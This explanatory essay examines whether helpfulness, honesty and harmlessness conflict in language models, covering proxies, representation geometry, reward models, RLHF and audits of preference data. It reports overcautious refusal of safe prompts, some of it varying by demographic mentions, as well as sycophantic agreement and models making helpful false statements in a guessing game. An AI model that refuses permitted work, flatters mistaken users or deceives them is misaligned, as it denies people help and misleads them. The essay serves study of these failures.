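# Do helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness oppose one another inside language models?

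## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are three aims that developers commonly set for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. The trio comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021), which called an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers often describe the aims as opposed because safety training can make a model refuse innocent questions, and training for usefulness can make it help with dangerous ones. Some place the opposition in the model's internal activity that encodes each aim, while others trace it to the training data and methods. Better training can remove a conflict that training created, but not an intrinsic conflict, which remains for any data, training method and model size because of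 what the task demands.

The 2021 account defines helpfulness as making a clear, concise attempt at the task, asking for missing details, and redirecting ill-informed requests. Honesty means giving accurate information with the right degree of confidence (statements made with 80% confidence should be true 80% of the time) and being truthful about one's own abilities and internal state. Harmlessness means avoiding offensive or discriminatory content, declining to help with dangerous acts, and taking care with sensitive advice.

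Askell and colleagues expected these aims to conflict sometimes, writing that "the best AI behavior will involve a compromise between them". In an appendix, they separated two kinds of conflict. The first is among one person's own interests, as when an honest answer hurts the feelings of the person who asked for it. The second is between different people's interests, as when one user wants help building a bomb to use against others. They thought the first kind might be superficial. If being harmed is never in someone's interest, and withholding a benefit always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness become the same condition, and honesty follows from it because people value honesty. This argument depends heavily on the definitions, and it doesn't help an assistant decide how to break bad news. Redefining the terms also doesn't resolve the bomb case, since no assistant can fully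 serve both the attacker and the victims.

### What researchers measure instead

None of the aims is easy to measure, so experiments use stand-ins, and a conflict between stand-ins need not be a conflict between aims.

Helpfulness is usually measured by compliance, or by a rating that rewards compliance. But complying may not help when the request is a poor way to get what the user wants. If someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, a compliant assistant starts writing assembly, when suggesting a different approach might be more helpful. Ratings can also differ from what users want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, relied mainly on the preferences of hired labelers, who had not written most of the prompts and could misjudge what the users wanted.

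Researchers use factual accuracy as a stand-in for honesty. The two differ because an honest speaker can be wrong and a liar can say something true by accident. Testing honesty properly means comparing a model's output with its "belief". The InstructGPT team saw no way to infer beliefs, so it measured truthfulness instead, partly with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions.

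Refusal is used as a proxy for harmlessness, but an imperfect one. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small scoring models on harmlessness data alone and tested them on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that only sound unsafe. The models scored the right reply higher on 98.67% of the prompts that called for refusal and on 5.76% of those that called for an answer. A rule that always favoured refusal would get 100% and 0%. The models learned something close to that rule, so a finding that it conflicts with helpfulness would be a finding about refusal rather than harmlessness.

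*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a different dataset to represent each aim: TruthfulQA for honesty, the preferred and rejected replies in HH-RLHF (a public dataset of human preferences) for harmlessness, and high and low ratings from a third dataset for helpfulness. Differences in topic or style among the datasets can therefore affect the comparison of the aims.

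### Directions, angles and what they leave open

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token. A direction is a unit vector in the same space, and the dot product of an activation with a direction gives the reading along that direction. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a reading of 3 along (1, 0) and 4 along (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between two directions runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). If the directions for two aims have a cosine above 0, this indicates that the aims share something, while a cosine near 0 indicates that they are separable and one below 0 that they are opposed.

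All this assumes that models encode concepts as directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that people use the hypothesis to mean at least three things. One is that the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Another is that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can predict whether the output will be in French. A third is that adding a vector to the activations switches the output from English to French without changing other concepts.

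The linear representation hypothesis does not hold for everything a model encodes. Days of the week, for instance, form a circle in some models. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore argue that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Their survey includes an example from OthelloGPT, a model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" against "your" stones reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour. "Harmlessness" could likewise be a poor choice of feature. Lee and colleagues also point out that a probe can read a property from the activations even if the model doesn't use that property to produce its output.

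Another difficulty is that training does not fix the angles between directions. Park and colleagues showed that at the final layer one can apply any invertible linear map to the vectors for output words, make a compensating change to the vectors for the context, and leave every output probability unchanged. For example, the map that keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (−1, 1) changes the angle between these directions from 90° to 135°. This turns a separable pair into an opposed pair, although the model behaves identically. How serious this is depends on where one measures the angle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, found that similar freedom inside the attention mechanism makes angles meaningless at its query and key vectors but does not affect the residual stream, the main vector that each layer reads and updates. A cosine is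 therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the layer, the place within the layer where it was measured, and the definition of angle used.

### Why unrelated features can point against each other

Models can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

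In the pentagon, crowding makes an active feature produce false readings for the others. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours falsely read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81. The network's output step sets negative values to zero, so only the false readings of 0.31 remain to be filtered out or accepted as error. This is one form of interference, a term for any unwanted effect that changing or training one aim has on another.

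The features in these experiments were synthetic and had no meanings that could conflict, yet some pairs had a cosine of −1. Opposite directions are therefore not enough to show that two aims conflict. But crowding is a weaker explanation for them in a real model than in two dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the next layer reads them linearly. Opposite pairs also worked in the toy networks because sparse features seldom occur together, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness are both relevant to many replies.

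Features can also overlap because they are related. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) splits the overlap between two features into an intrinsic part, which persists however large the model's dimension grows, and a packing residual, which arises because that dimension is finite. The intrinsic part depends on the task and on which features occur together in the data. It could survive any increase in size and still change with a different dataset, so it does not by itself establish an intrinsic conflict in the strict sense.

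### Reward models, RLHF and the Pareto frontier

Training brings the aims together through a reward model, a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single score for a reply. It learns from pairs of replies in which people (or an AI judge) have marked the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

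If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(2 − 1), or about 73%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Because a reward model outputs one number, a model trained on both aims has to combine them into a single score, even when they favor different replies. In an example from Tanwar and Atanasova, a user asks for an email address. The model trained on harmlessness scores a refusal on privacy grounds above the informative reply, while the models trained on helpfulness or on both aims score the informative reply higher.

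Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to train the assistant. The classic recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, first teaches a model to follow instructions from examples, then trains a reward model, then adjusts the assistant to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

The KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to refuse or answer a borderline question, and the reward model scores refusal one point higher. At the optimum, the odds of refusal are e^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the model refuses 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so a mild preference in the labels makes the model refuse almost every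 time, even though the aims of training are the same. Leading developers now use many more rounds of training than this recipe does, so a conflict found with it may not appear in their models.

Comparing the resulting models requires the idea of a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no aim can improve without another getting worse. Suppose three models score (80, 60), (60, 80) and (55, 55) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The third is off the frontier because both of the others beat it on both aims. Choosing between the first two means giving up some of one aim for more of the other, but a new model that scored (80, 80) would remove that tradeoff.

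### Four claims under one name

"The aims oppose one another" can mean any of the following:

1. No single answer satisfies all three aims, at least for some requests.
2. The internal directions for the aims point against each other.
3. A training step for one aim worsens another.
4. Benchmark scores trade off across models or training runs.

Papers easily shift between these. Ma and colleagues studied the attention heads (small components of a layer) that harmlessness and honesty share. They found that the directions for the two aims were nearly perpendicular in most of these heads and opposed in a small subset. They suggested that the subset might reflect "a fundamental tension" between the aims, but the geometry alone cannot support a conclusion about what the aims require.

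The angle between two directions is only loosely connected to how the scores change, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the helpfulness direction is (1, 0) and the harmlessness direction lies at one of three angles to it. Suppose also that training shifts the activations, and that each score changes by the dot product of its direction with that shift. The table compares two shifts of length 1. The first is always (−0.5, 0.87), and the second points halfway between the two directions.

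| Harmlessness direction | Angle and cosine | Fixed shift: helpfulness, harmlessness | Halfway shift: each aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.87) | 60°, 0.5 (overlapping) | −0.5, +0.5 | +0.87 |
| (0, 1) | 90°, 0 (separable) | −0.5, +0.87 | +0.71 |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | 120°, −0.5 (opposed) | −0.5, +1 | +0.5 |

In every row, whether the directions overlap or oppose each other, the fixed shift raises harmlessness and lowers helpfulness, while the halfway shift improves both. Opposition makes joint gains smaller, and at 180° they vanish, but at smaller angles the outcome depends on which shift the training produces. Scores can also trade off for reasons outside the model. The InstructGPT team told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

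Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. The claim that no answer satisfies all three aims concerns requests and labels, so researchers can test it without examining a model. The test is whether careful people who agree on the facts and on whom the assistant serves still cannot write an acceptable reply. To show that directions inside a model are opposed, researchers need cosines that are reliably below zero and lower than those between unrelated properties, measured at a stated layer on data matched in topic and style. They must then add a direction, or switch off the components that carry it, to find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To show that a training step does harm, they need to compare reward models and assistants trained on one aim with those trained on several, using a control that receives the same amount of unrelated training. To study a trade-off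 in scores, they need enough models to trace a frontier, and then a change of data or method to see whether the frontier moves. If it moves outwards, training caused at least part of the trade-off. If it doesn't move, the case for an intrinsic conflict is stronger, but no experiment can cover all possible data and methods, so that case also needs an argument from the requests themselves.

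## Conflicts already present in requests and preference data

Some conflicts exist before a model learns anything. If a request has no good answer, or if the rules for labelling answers clash, training can pass the conflict on to the model regardless of how it represents helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

### One request, four answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant how much rat poison would kill a dog. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the same information serves innocent and harmful purposes. Most people who ask probably have a dog that has just eaten some, but a few may want to kill a neighbour's dog, and both groups send the assistant the same words. The table gives four possible answers with invented scores out of 10. The helpfulness score is for the worried owner, and the harmlessness score covers everyone who might ask. One answer dominates another if it scores at least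 as high on every aim and higher on at least one.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help: the lethal dose by body weight | 9 | 10 | 3 | – |
| Flat refusal: "I can't help with that" | 1 | 10 | 8 | Safe partial help |
| Safe partial help: treat any amount as an emergency, call a vet now and take the packet along | 8 | 10 | 9 | – |
| Comforting falsehood: "A little won't hurt a dog" | 2 | 0 | 2 | Full help, safe partial help |

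The refusal gives the owner no information and may delay the dog's treatment, so safe partial help dominates it. The falsehood gets 2 for helpfulness only because the owner feels better for a while.

A conflict is *unavoidable* if it remains among the best possible answers. In this example, the conflict is between full help and safe partial help. An owner who lives hours from a clinic might need the dose to decide whether to set off, and no wording can give the figure to that owner while withholding it from a poisoner. The conflict is small, and whether it exists at all depends on the scorer. Someone who valued the advice to call a vet more than the figure might give safe partial help 9 and full help 8, and then safe partial help would dominate every other answer. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that leaves less room for safe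 help, a request for instructions on stealing without getting caught. An assistant can try to talk the person out of it, but it can't provide the instructions and stay harmless.

A *conflict that a better answer removes* arises when the labeller has too few answers to choose from. If the only choices are full help and the flat refusal, the more helpful answer is the less harmless one. Safe partial help removes most of this conflict because it scores one point lower than full help on helpfulness but six points higher on harmlessness.

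A *labelling conflict* comes from the scoring rule. If the guidelines count any discussion of poison as harmful, safe partial help might fall from 9 to 5 on harmlessness and no longer dominate the refusal. The data would then contain a tradeoff between usefulness and safety that the owner doesn't face. Labellers can also create a conflict if they score helpfulness by how reassured the owner feels. The falsehood might then get 10, and no other answer would dominate it.

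These conflicts all look the same in a dataset, where one label favours answer A and another favours answer B. To tell them apart, someone has to read the answers, try to write a better one, and find out what the labellers were told to do.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Much of the evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict comes from HH-RLHF, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there.

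For the helpful half of the dataset, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more *harmful* reply. The other reply then counts as the preferred one in training. The first round of collection produced about 44,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless comparisons. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and its researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

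Because of this design, the two halves differ in their requests as well as their aims. Conversations in the helpful half tend to improve as they go on, while those in the harmless half get worse. Workers also judged each pair of replies on only one of the two aims, so the dataset cannot directly show how often the more helpful of two replies is also the more harmful.

Bai and colleagues tested for conflict by training preference models (also called reward models) on different mixtures of the two halves. The mixtures ranged from all helpful to all harmless in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. A model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the preferred reply about half the time, but models trained on only one half did far worse than that when tested on the other. Bai and colleagues took this as evidence that the two aims are anti-correlated.

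However, the result may reflect a rule that was too simple. "Prefer the reply that engages with the request" probably fits most of the helpful half and fails on much of the harmless half, while "prefer the reply that holds back" does the reverse. A conditional rule that engages with ordinary requests and holds back on dangerous ones could fit both halves, but a model trained on only one half can fit most of its data without learning the condition.

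The effect of size supports this reading. Models trained on a mixture did well on both halves, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. In another test, when Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggested that larger models might be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If the two halves had required incompatible judgements about the same requests, extra size could not have helped this much. Accuracy still fell slightly at 52 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show whether that drop would vanish in a larger model.

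### What the harmless labels favour

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the data. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, and it is easier to learn than helpfulness. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to change the person's mind. But the later turns contained almost no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request, because workers had always continued the conversation from the worse reply. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the better reply instead. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also reports that crowdworkers' labels rewarded evasive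 replies to harmful prompts.

Two years later, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the harmless half by reading about 4,200 of the conversations that workers had marked as less harmful. They sorted them into three groups:

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The reply was harmless only because the model had failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it.
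- **Harmful (43.7%).** The reply answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions, and it won only because the alternative was worse.

Only one person read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the acceptable group is clearly small. HH-RLHF's labels favoured a failed reply nearly four times as often as a good refusal or explanation, so the common complaint that the dataset rewards refusal is only partly right. Workers seldom had safe partial help to choose from. Better answers might therefore remove many of the conflicts in this half, although nobody has tried to write one for each request.

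Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models, chosen because they had little earlier safety training, on the helpful half alone and on the full dataset. The word "sorry" appeared in 0.1% of replies from GPT-2 trained on the helpful half and in 20% of replies from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset. The second version also refused far more safe prompts. Some of its refusals seemed to depend on who the prompt was about. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people, possibly because terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless half, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful half. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained such a term lowered refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts, so part of the change may reflect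 a weaker tendency to refuse.

HH-RLHF has also shaped how researchers talk about the problem. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues. Half of the papers attributed a tradeoff or alignment tax to safety itself, rather than to poor data or oversimplified objectives.

Label noise also explains some of the disagreement. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with those of GPT-4 Turbo and with the scores of a reward model trained on the dataset. The reward model scored the reply that humans had rejected higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted that label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched it both times. The two models could share a bias, but ambiguous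 or mistaken human labels are a simpler explanation for many of these disagreements.

### How often the labels disagree

To count conflicts directly, researchers need people to judge the same pair of replies for both helpfulness and harmlessness. BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers about safety topics, includes both kinds of label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that these labels favoured different replies in 53.83% of pairs, which they described as a strong conflict.

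Two unrelated labels would disagree on half of all pairs, and these disagree on 53.83%. For labels that each pick one of two replies, the correlation is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, here 46.17% − 53.83%, or about −0.08. On average, then, the labels are close to independent rather than opposed, though the average could hide strong opposition on dangerous requests and agreement on ordinary ones. The result is quite different for HelpSteer, a dataset that rates qualities such as correctness and verbosity but not harmlessness. Li and colleagues found some disagreement among three of its labels in 11.86% of pairs, whereas three unrelated labels would disagree in 75%.

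The labelling instructions help explain why the BeaverTails labels are nearly independent. *BeaverTails* (2023) explains that labellers judged how well a reply addressed the prompt without regard to harm, so a detailed, step-by-step answer to a dangerous question could count as very helpful. Keeping the two judgements separate is useful for training. But this meaning of helpfulness is narrower than the 2021 definition, under which a helpful assistant sometimes redirects the user. Instructions based on that definition might produce a lower rate of conflict from the same replies.

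Li and colleagues also propose a way to identify conflicts that a better answer removes. Given reply A, which is more helpful, and reply B, which is more harmless, they look for a reply C that is more helpful and more harmless than both. If C exists, the choice between A and B was a false one. Safe partial help in the dog example fails this demanding standard because it scores one point lower on helpfulness than full help. Li and colleagues had a language model write and revise the candidates, then kept those that models trained on the same labels scored higher than the originals. Mistakes in the labels can therefore affect which replies are kept, and a person would need to check C before concluding that the original conflict was avoidable.

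Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that indiscriminately deleting pairs with conflicting labels could discard useful information and make the trained model worse. Their method chooses which pairs to label and on which aims, and it leaves conflicting pairs eligible. A model can still learn which reply is more useful and which is safer from a pair made up of a fully helpful reply and a refusal, even though the pair doesn't contain the best answer.

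Results for medical questions differ from those for red-teaming. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) asked clinicians to choose between answers from language models and to rate each answer on several criteria, including harmlessness. In about 5,200 comparisons, the clinicians rated the chosen answer less harmless than the other in 4.0% of cases, equally harmless in 42.0% and more harmless in 54.0%. Their preferences seldom opposed safety, but often didn't reflect a difference in safety either. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, although these groups of features overlap heavily. Refusals and advice to seek care predicted almost nothing, perhaps because few answers contained either. The study measured overall preference rather than helpfulness alone, so its 4.0% isn't directly comparable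 with the rate in BeaverTails, but it does suggest that frequent conflict is not a general feature of how people compare answers.

### Honesty against helpfulness

People often round the time or simplify an explanation because the listener will find that more useful. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, turned this kind of choice into a game. The model plays a guide to tourists who each pick one of three mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and pattern, which the guide knows and the tourist doesn't. The guide makes one statement, such as "spots are +1", and the tourist uses it to choose. Liu and colleagues scored each statement with

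utility = λ · helpfulness + (1 − λ) · honesty.

Honesty is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the average value of the mushroom the tourist would pick after hearing the statement. The weight λ runs from 0, where only truth matters, to 1, where only the tourist's result matters. A false statement scores higher than a true one when λ times the extra value it brings exceeds 2(1 − λ). λ therefore has to be above 2/3 if the falsehood gains the tourist one point, and above 1/2 if it gains two.

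In the first experiment, the model could choose from 30 statements. Liu and colleagues estimated λ from its choices, both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Model | λ when answering directly | λ after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat (with RLHF) | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct (with RLHF) | 0.50 | 0.85 |
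| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Writing out their reasoning made most of the weaker models more helpful but often less truthful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, however, always made true statements and usually made helpful ones. RLHF made both LLaMA 2 and Mixtral more truthful and more helpful, although the weight λ rose in one and fell in the other. λ describes how a model chooses when the two aims conflict, so it can change while performance on both improves.

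In the second experiment, the model could no longer choose a better answer. It could only make a given statement or stay silent, and Liu and colleagues picked statements that were either false but helpful or true but unhelpful. For example, saying that red is worth +1 when it is worth 0 is false, but it steers the tourist away from a bad blue mushroom. Without RLHF, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral favoured helpfulness over honesty. With RLHF, they balanced the two more evenly. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first, it refused to make false statements under a neutral prompt but made some when the prompt stressed helpfulness. A third experiment replaced the mushrooms with houses and restaurant meals, and the GPT models' choices in it depended almost exclusively on honesty when they answered without written reasoning.

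These models are now several generations old and their λ values are of historical interest, but the contrast between the first two experiments still matters for test design. The strongest models usually found a statement that was both true and useful when they had 30 to choose from. When the only options were one statement or silence, they had to give something up because the researchers had built the conflict into the options. A benchmark of forced choices can therefore measure which aim a model puts first, but not how often the aims conflict in ordinary use.

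### Labels that favour agreement

Labellers can also create a conflict between honesty and helpfulness by rewarding answers that are pleasant to read. Anthropic told the HH-RLHF crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. Bai and colleagues saw the effect in their preference models, whose most confident mistakes on a separate test were failures of honesty. In the worst case, a model scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections far above a reply that admitted not knowing.

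Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports an early search for its source in the helpful half of HH-RLHF. The researchers described each pair of replies by 23 features and used a regression to find which features predicted the workers' choices. Other things being equal, workers favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. They also favoured truthful replies. Their choices therefore favoured both honesty and agreement, which conflict when the user is mistaken.

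RLHF can amplify a slight preference for agreement, just as it can amplify one for refusal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when agreeable replies are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring replies, and identifies a form of labeller bias that predicts when the reward will favour agreement over correctness. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose labellers pick a flattering reply over an honest one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives a reward gap of 0.2. If the starting model gives each reply equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy under RLHF flatters the user 88% of the time.

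*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a later comparison of 11 models that looked beyond factual agreement. It found that the models protected users' self-image more than people did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The comparison also found that preference datasets reward this behaviour.

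The newest audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), narrows the case that preference labels reward sycophancy. It re-examines the preference datasets HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Agreeing with a user who is right is both honest and helpful, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the conflict. The audit doesn't rule out pressure towards agreement in particular subjects or under particular labelling rules, and the amplification argument shows why a small average bias could still be harmful.

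Sycophancy can also arise without labels that favour it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models became less reliable and more sycophantic after training for warmth. The instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer style called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but required every factual detail to stay the same. If the rewriting followed these instructions, the warm replies were as accurate as the originals, and checking the training data for false statements would not have predicted the loss of reliability.

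## Finding a direction for each aim and measuring the angles

To find a direction for an aim, researchers compare a model's activations on answers that satisfy the aim with its activations on answers that don't. The direction reflects whatever differs between the two groups, so the labelling problems in datasets such as HH-RLHF can affect the angles between directions.

### From contrasting answers to a direction

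The simplest method is the difference in means. Researchers run both groups of answers through the model, record the activations at one layer, and compute

direction = mean activation on answers that satisfy the aim − mean activation on answers that violate it,

which they then scale to length 1. They also have to decide which tokens to use. Some take only the last token. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) instead averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so that a long answer counts no more than a short one. It also warns that the resulting direction may encode differences in content or style.

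The main alternative is to train a linear probe to tell the groups apart and use its weights as the direction. Logistic regression is one kind of probe. Another, linear discriminant analysis, takes the difference in means and gives less weight to dimensions in which activations vary a lot within each group. Suppose the two groups differ by (1, 1) on average, with a within-group variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The difference in means points 45° above the first axis. Discriminant analysis gives (1/9, 1), which points 84° above that axis, so the two directions are 39° apart even though both methods are sound.

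In real models, different methods sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared difference in means with logistic regression and found average cosines of 0.94–0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama. The cosine for honesty in Qwen was 0.80, which is an angle of 37°. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a much larger gap across 12 models. Discriminant analysis and another method fitted to the same two classes gave directions 73° apart on average, while a random direction was 88° away. An angle between two aims therefore means little if the study used a different method for each, and repeating the measurement with a second method is a useful check.

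Researchers should choose the layer before they look at any angles, using data kept out of training. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried several layers and three methods on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose logistic regression at layer 33 because those probes transferred best between different kinds of truth.

The usual validation score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. A useless direction scores 0.5. A high score on held-out data from the same source can be misleading, as Maruyama and Pace found when they followed harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They contrasted harmful prompts from BeaverTails with ordinary prompts from another dataset. AUROC was already very high at initialization, before the model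 had learned anything, because the two sources used different words. Rewriting the test prompts with new vocabulary lowered some early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The untrained model's score fell to near chance only when the harmful and harmless prompts also had the same structure. Testing an untrained copy of the model is therefore an easy way to check whether a high score comes from differences in the prompts' wording or structure.

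Validation should also cover the cases where a conflict is most likely. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including empirical, logical and ethical ones. The probes transferred well between these kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A direction drawn from factual questions may therefore miss the kind of honesty needed when a user is wrong. Post-training (the stages after a model's initial training on text) seems to widen this gap. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a general direction existed, but training on narrower datasets had not found it.

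As a further check on a direction, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes the difference in activations for each pair of answers used to compute it and measures the cosine between that difference and the overall direction. If the average cosine is low, the pairs don't share one direction, and an angle computed from their mean describes few of them.

### How other differences distort an angle

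If answers in the two groups differ in anything besides the aim, that difference becomes part of the measured direction too. The table shows how much this can matter, assuming that the true direction for each aim has length 1 and that the data adds an unrelated component, also of length 1 and perpendicular to both true directions.

| Leak | What enters the directions | Measured angle if the true angle is 90° | Measured angle if the true angle is 120° |
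|---|---|---|---|
| General quality: the preferred answers for both aims are better written | The same component in both | 60° | 76° |
| Refusal wording or length: harmless answers are short refusals, and helpful answers are long and never refuse | The component in one, its opposite in the other | 120° | 139° |
| Topic: the harmful examples are about crime and the harmless ones are about cooking | A component in one direction only | 90° | 111° |

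Opposed aims can appear to overlap if their directions partly reflect differences in quality, and separable aims can appear opposed if the directions partly reflect refusal wording. A topic difference that affects only one aim's direction moves the angle towards 90°, which can hide overlap or opposition.

Researchers can control for topic by contrasting two answers to the same request. They can also match the answers on length and on a separate rating of quality. To control for refusal wording, they need harmless answers that don't refuse and unhelpful answers that don't refuse, such as a rambling reply to an innocent question.

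Correlated labels also distort the angle, and they are harder to notice. Suppose the true directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are perpendicular, but only 25% of the helpful answers in a balanced dataset are harmless, compared with 75% of the unhelpful ones. The mean difference for helpfulness then includes half a unit of *harm*, and the one for harmlessness includes half a unit of *unhelpfulness*. Their cosine is −0.8, an angle of 143°, even though the model represents the two properties separately. By the same arithmetic, even the nearly independent labels in BeaverTails would turn a true angle of 90° into about 99°. Using equal numbers of answers that are helpful and harmless, helpful and harmful, unhelpful and harmless, and unhelpful and harmful removes the correlation.

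### What angle to expect by chance

The cosine between two random directions in a d-dimensional space averages 0, which corresponds to 90°, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For an attention head with 128 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.088, or about 5°, so roughly 95% of random pairs are between 80° and 100° apart. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016, or 0.9°, and the range narrows to 88°–92°.

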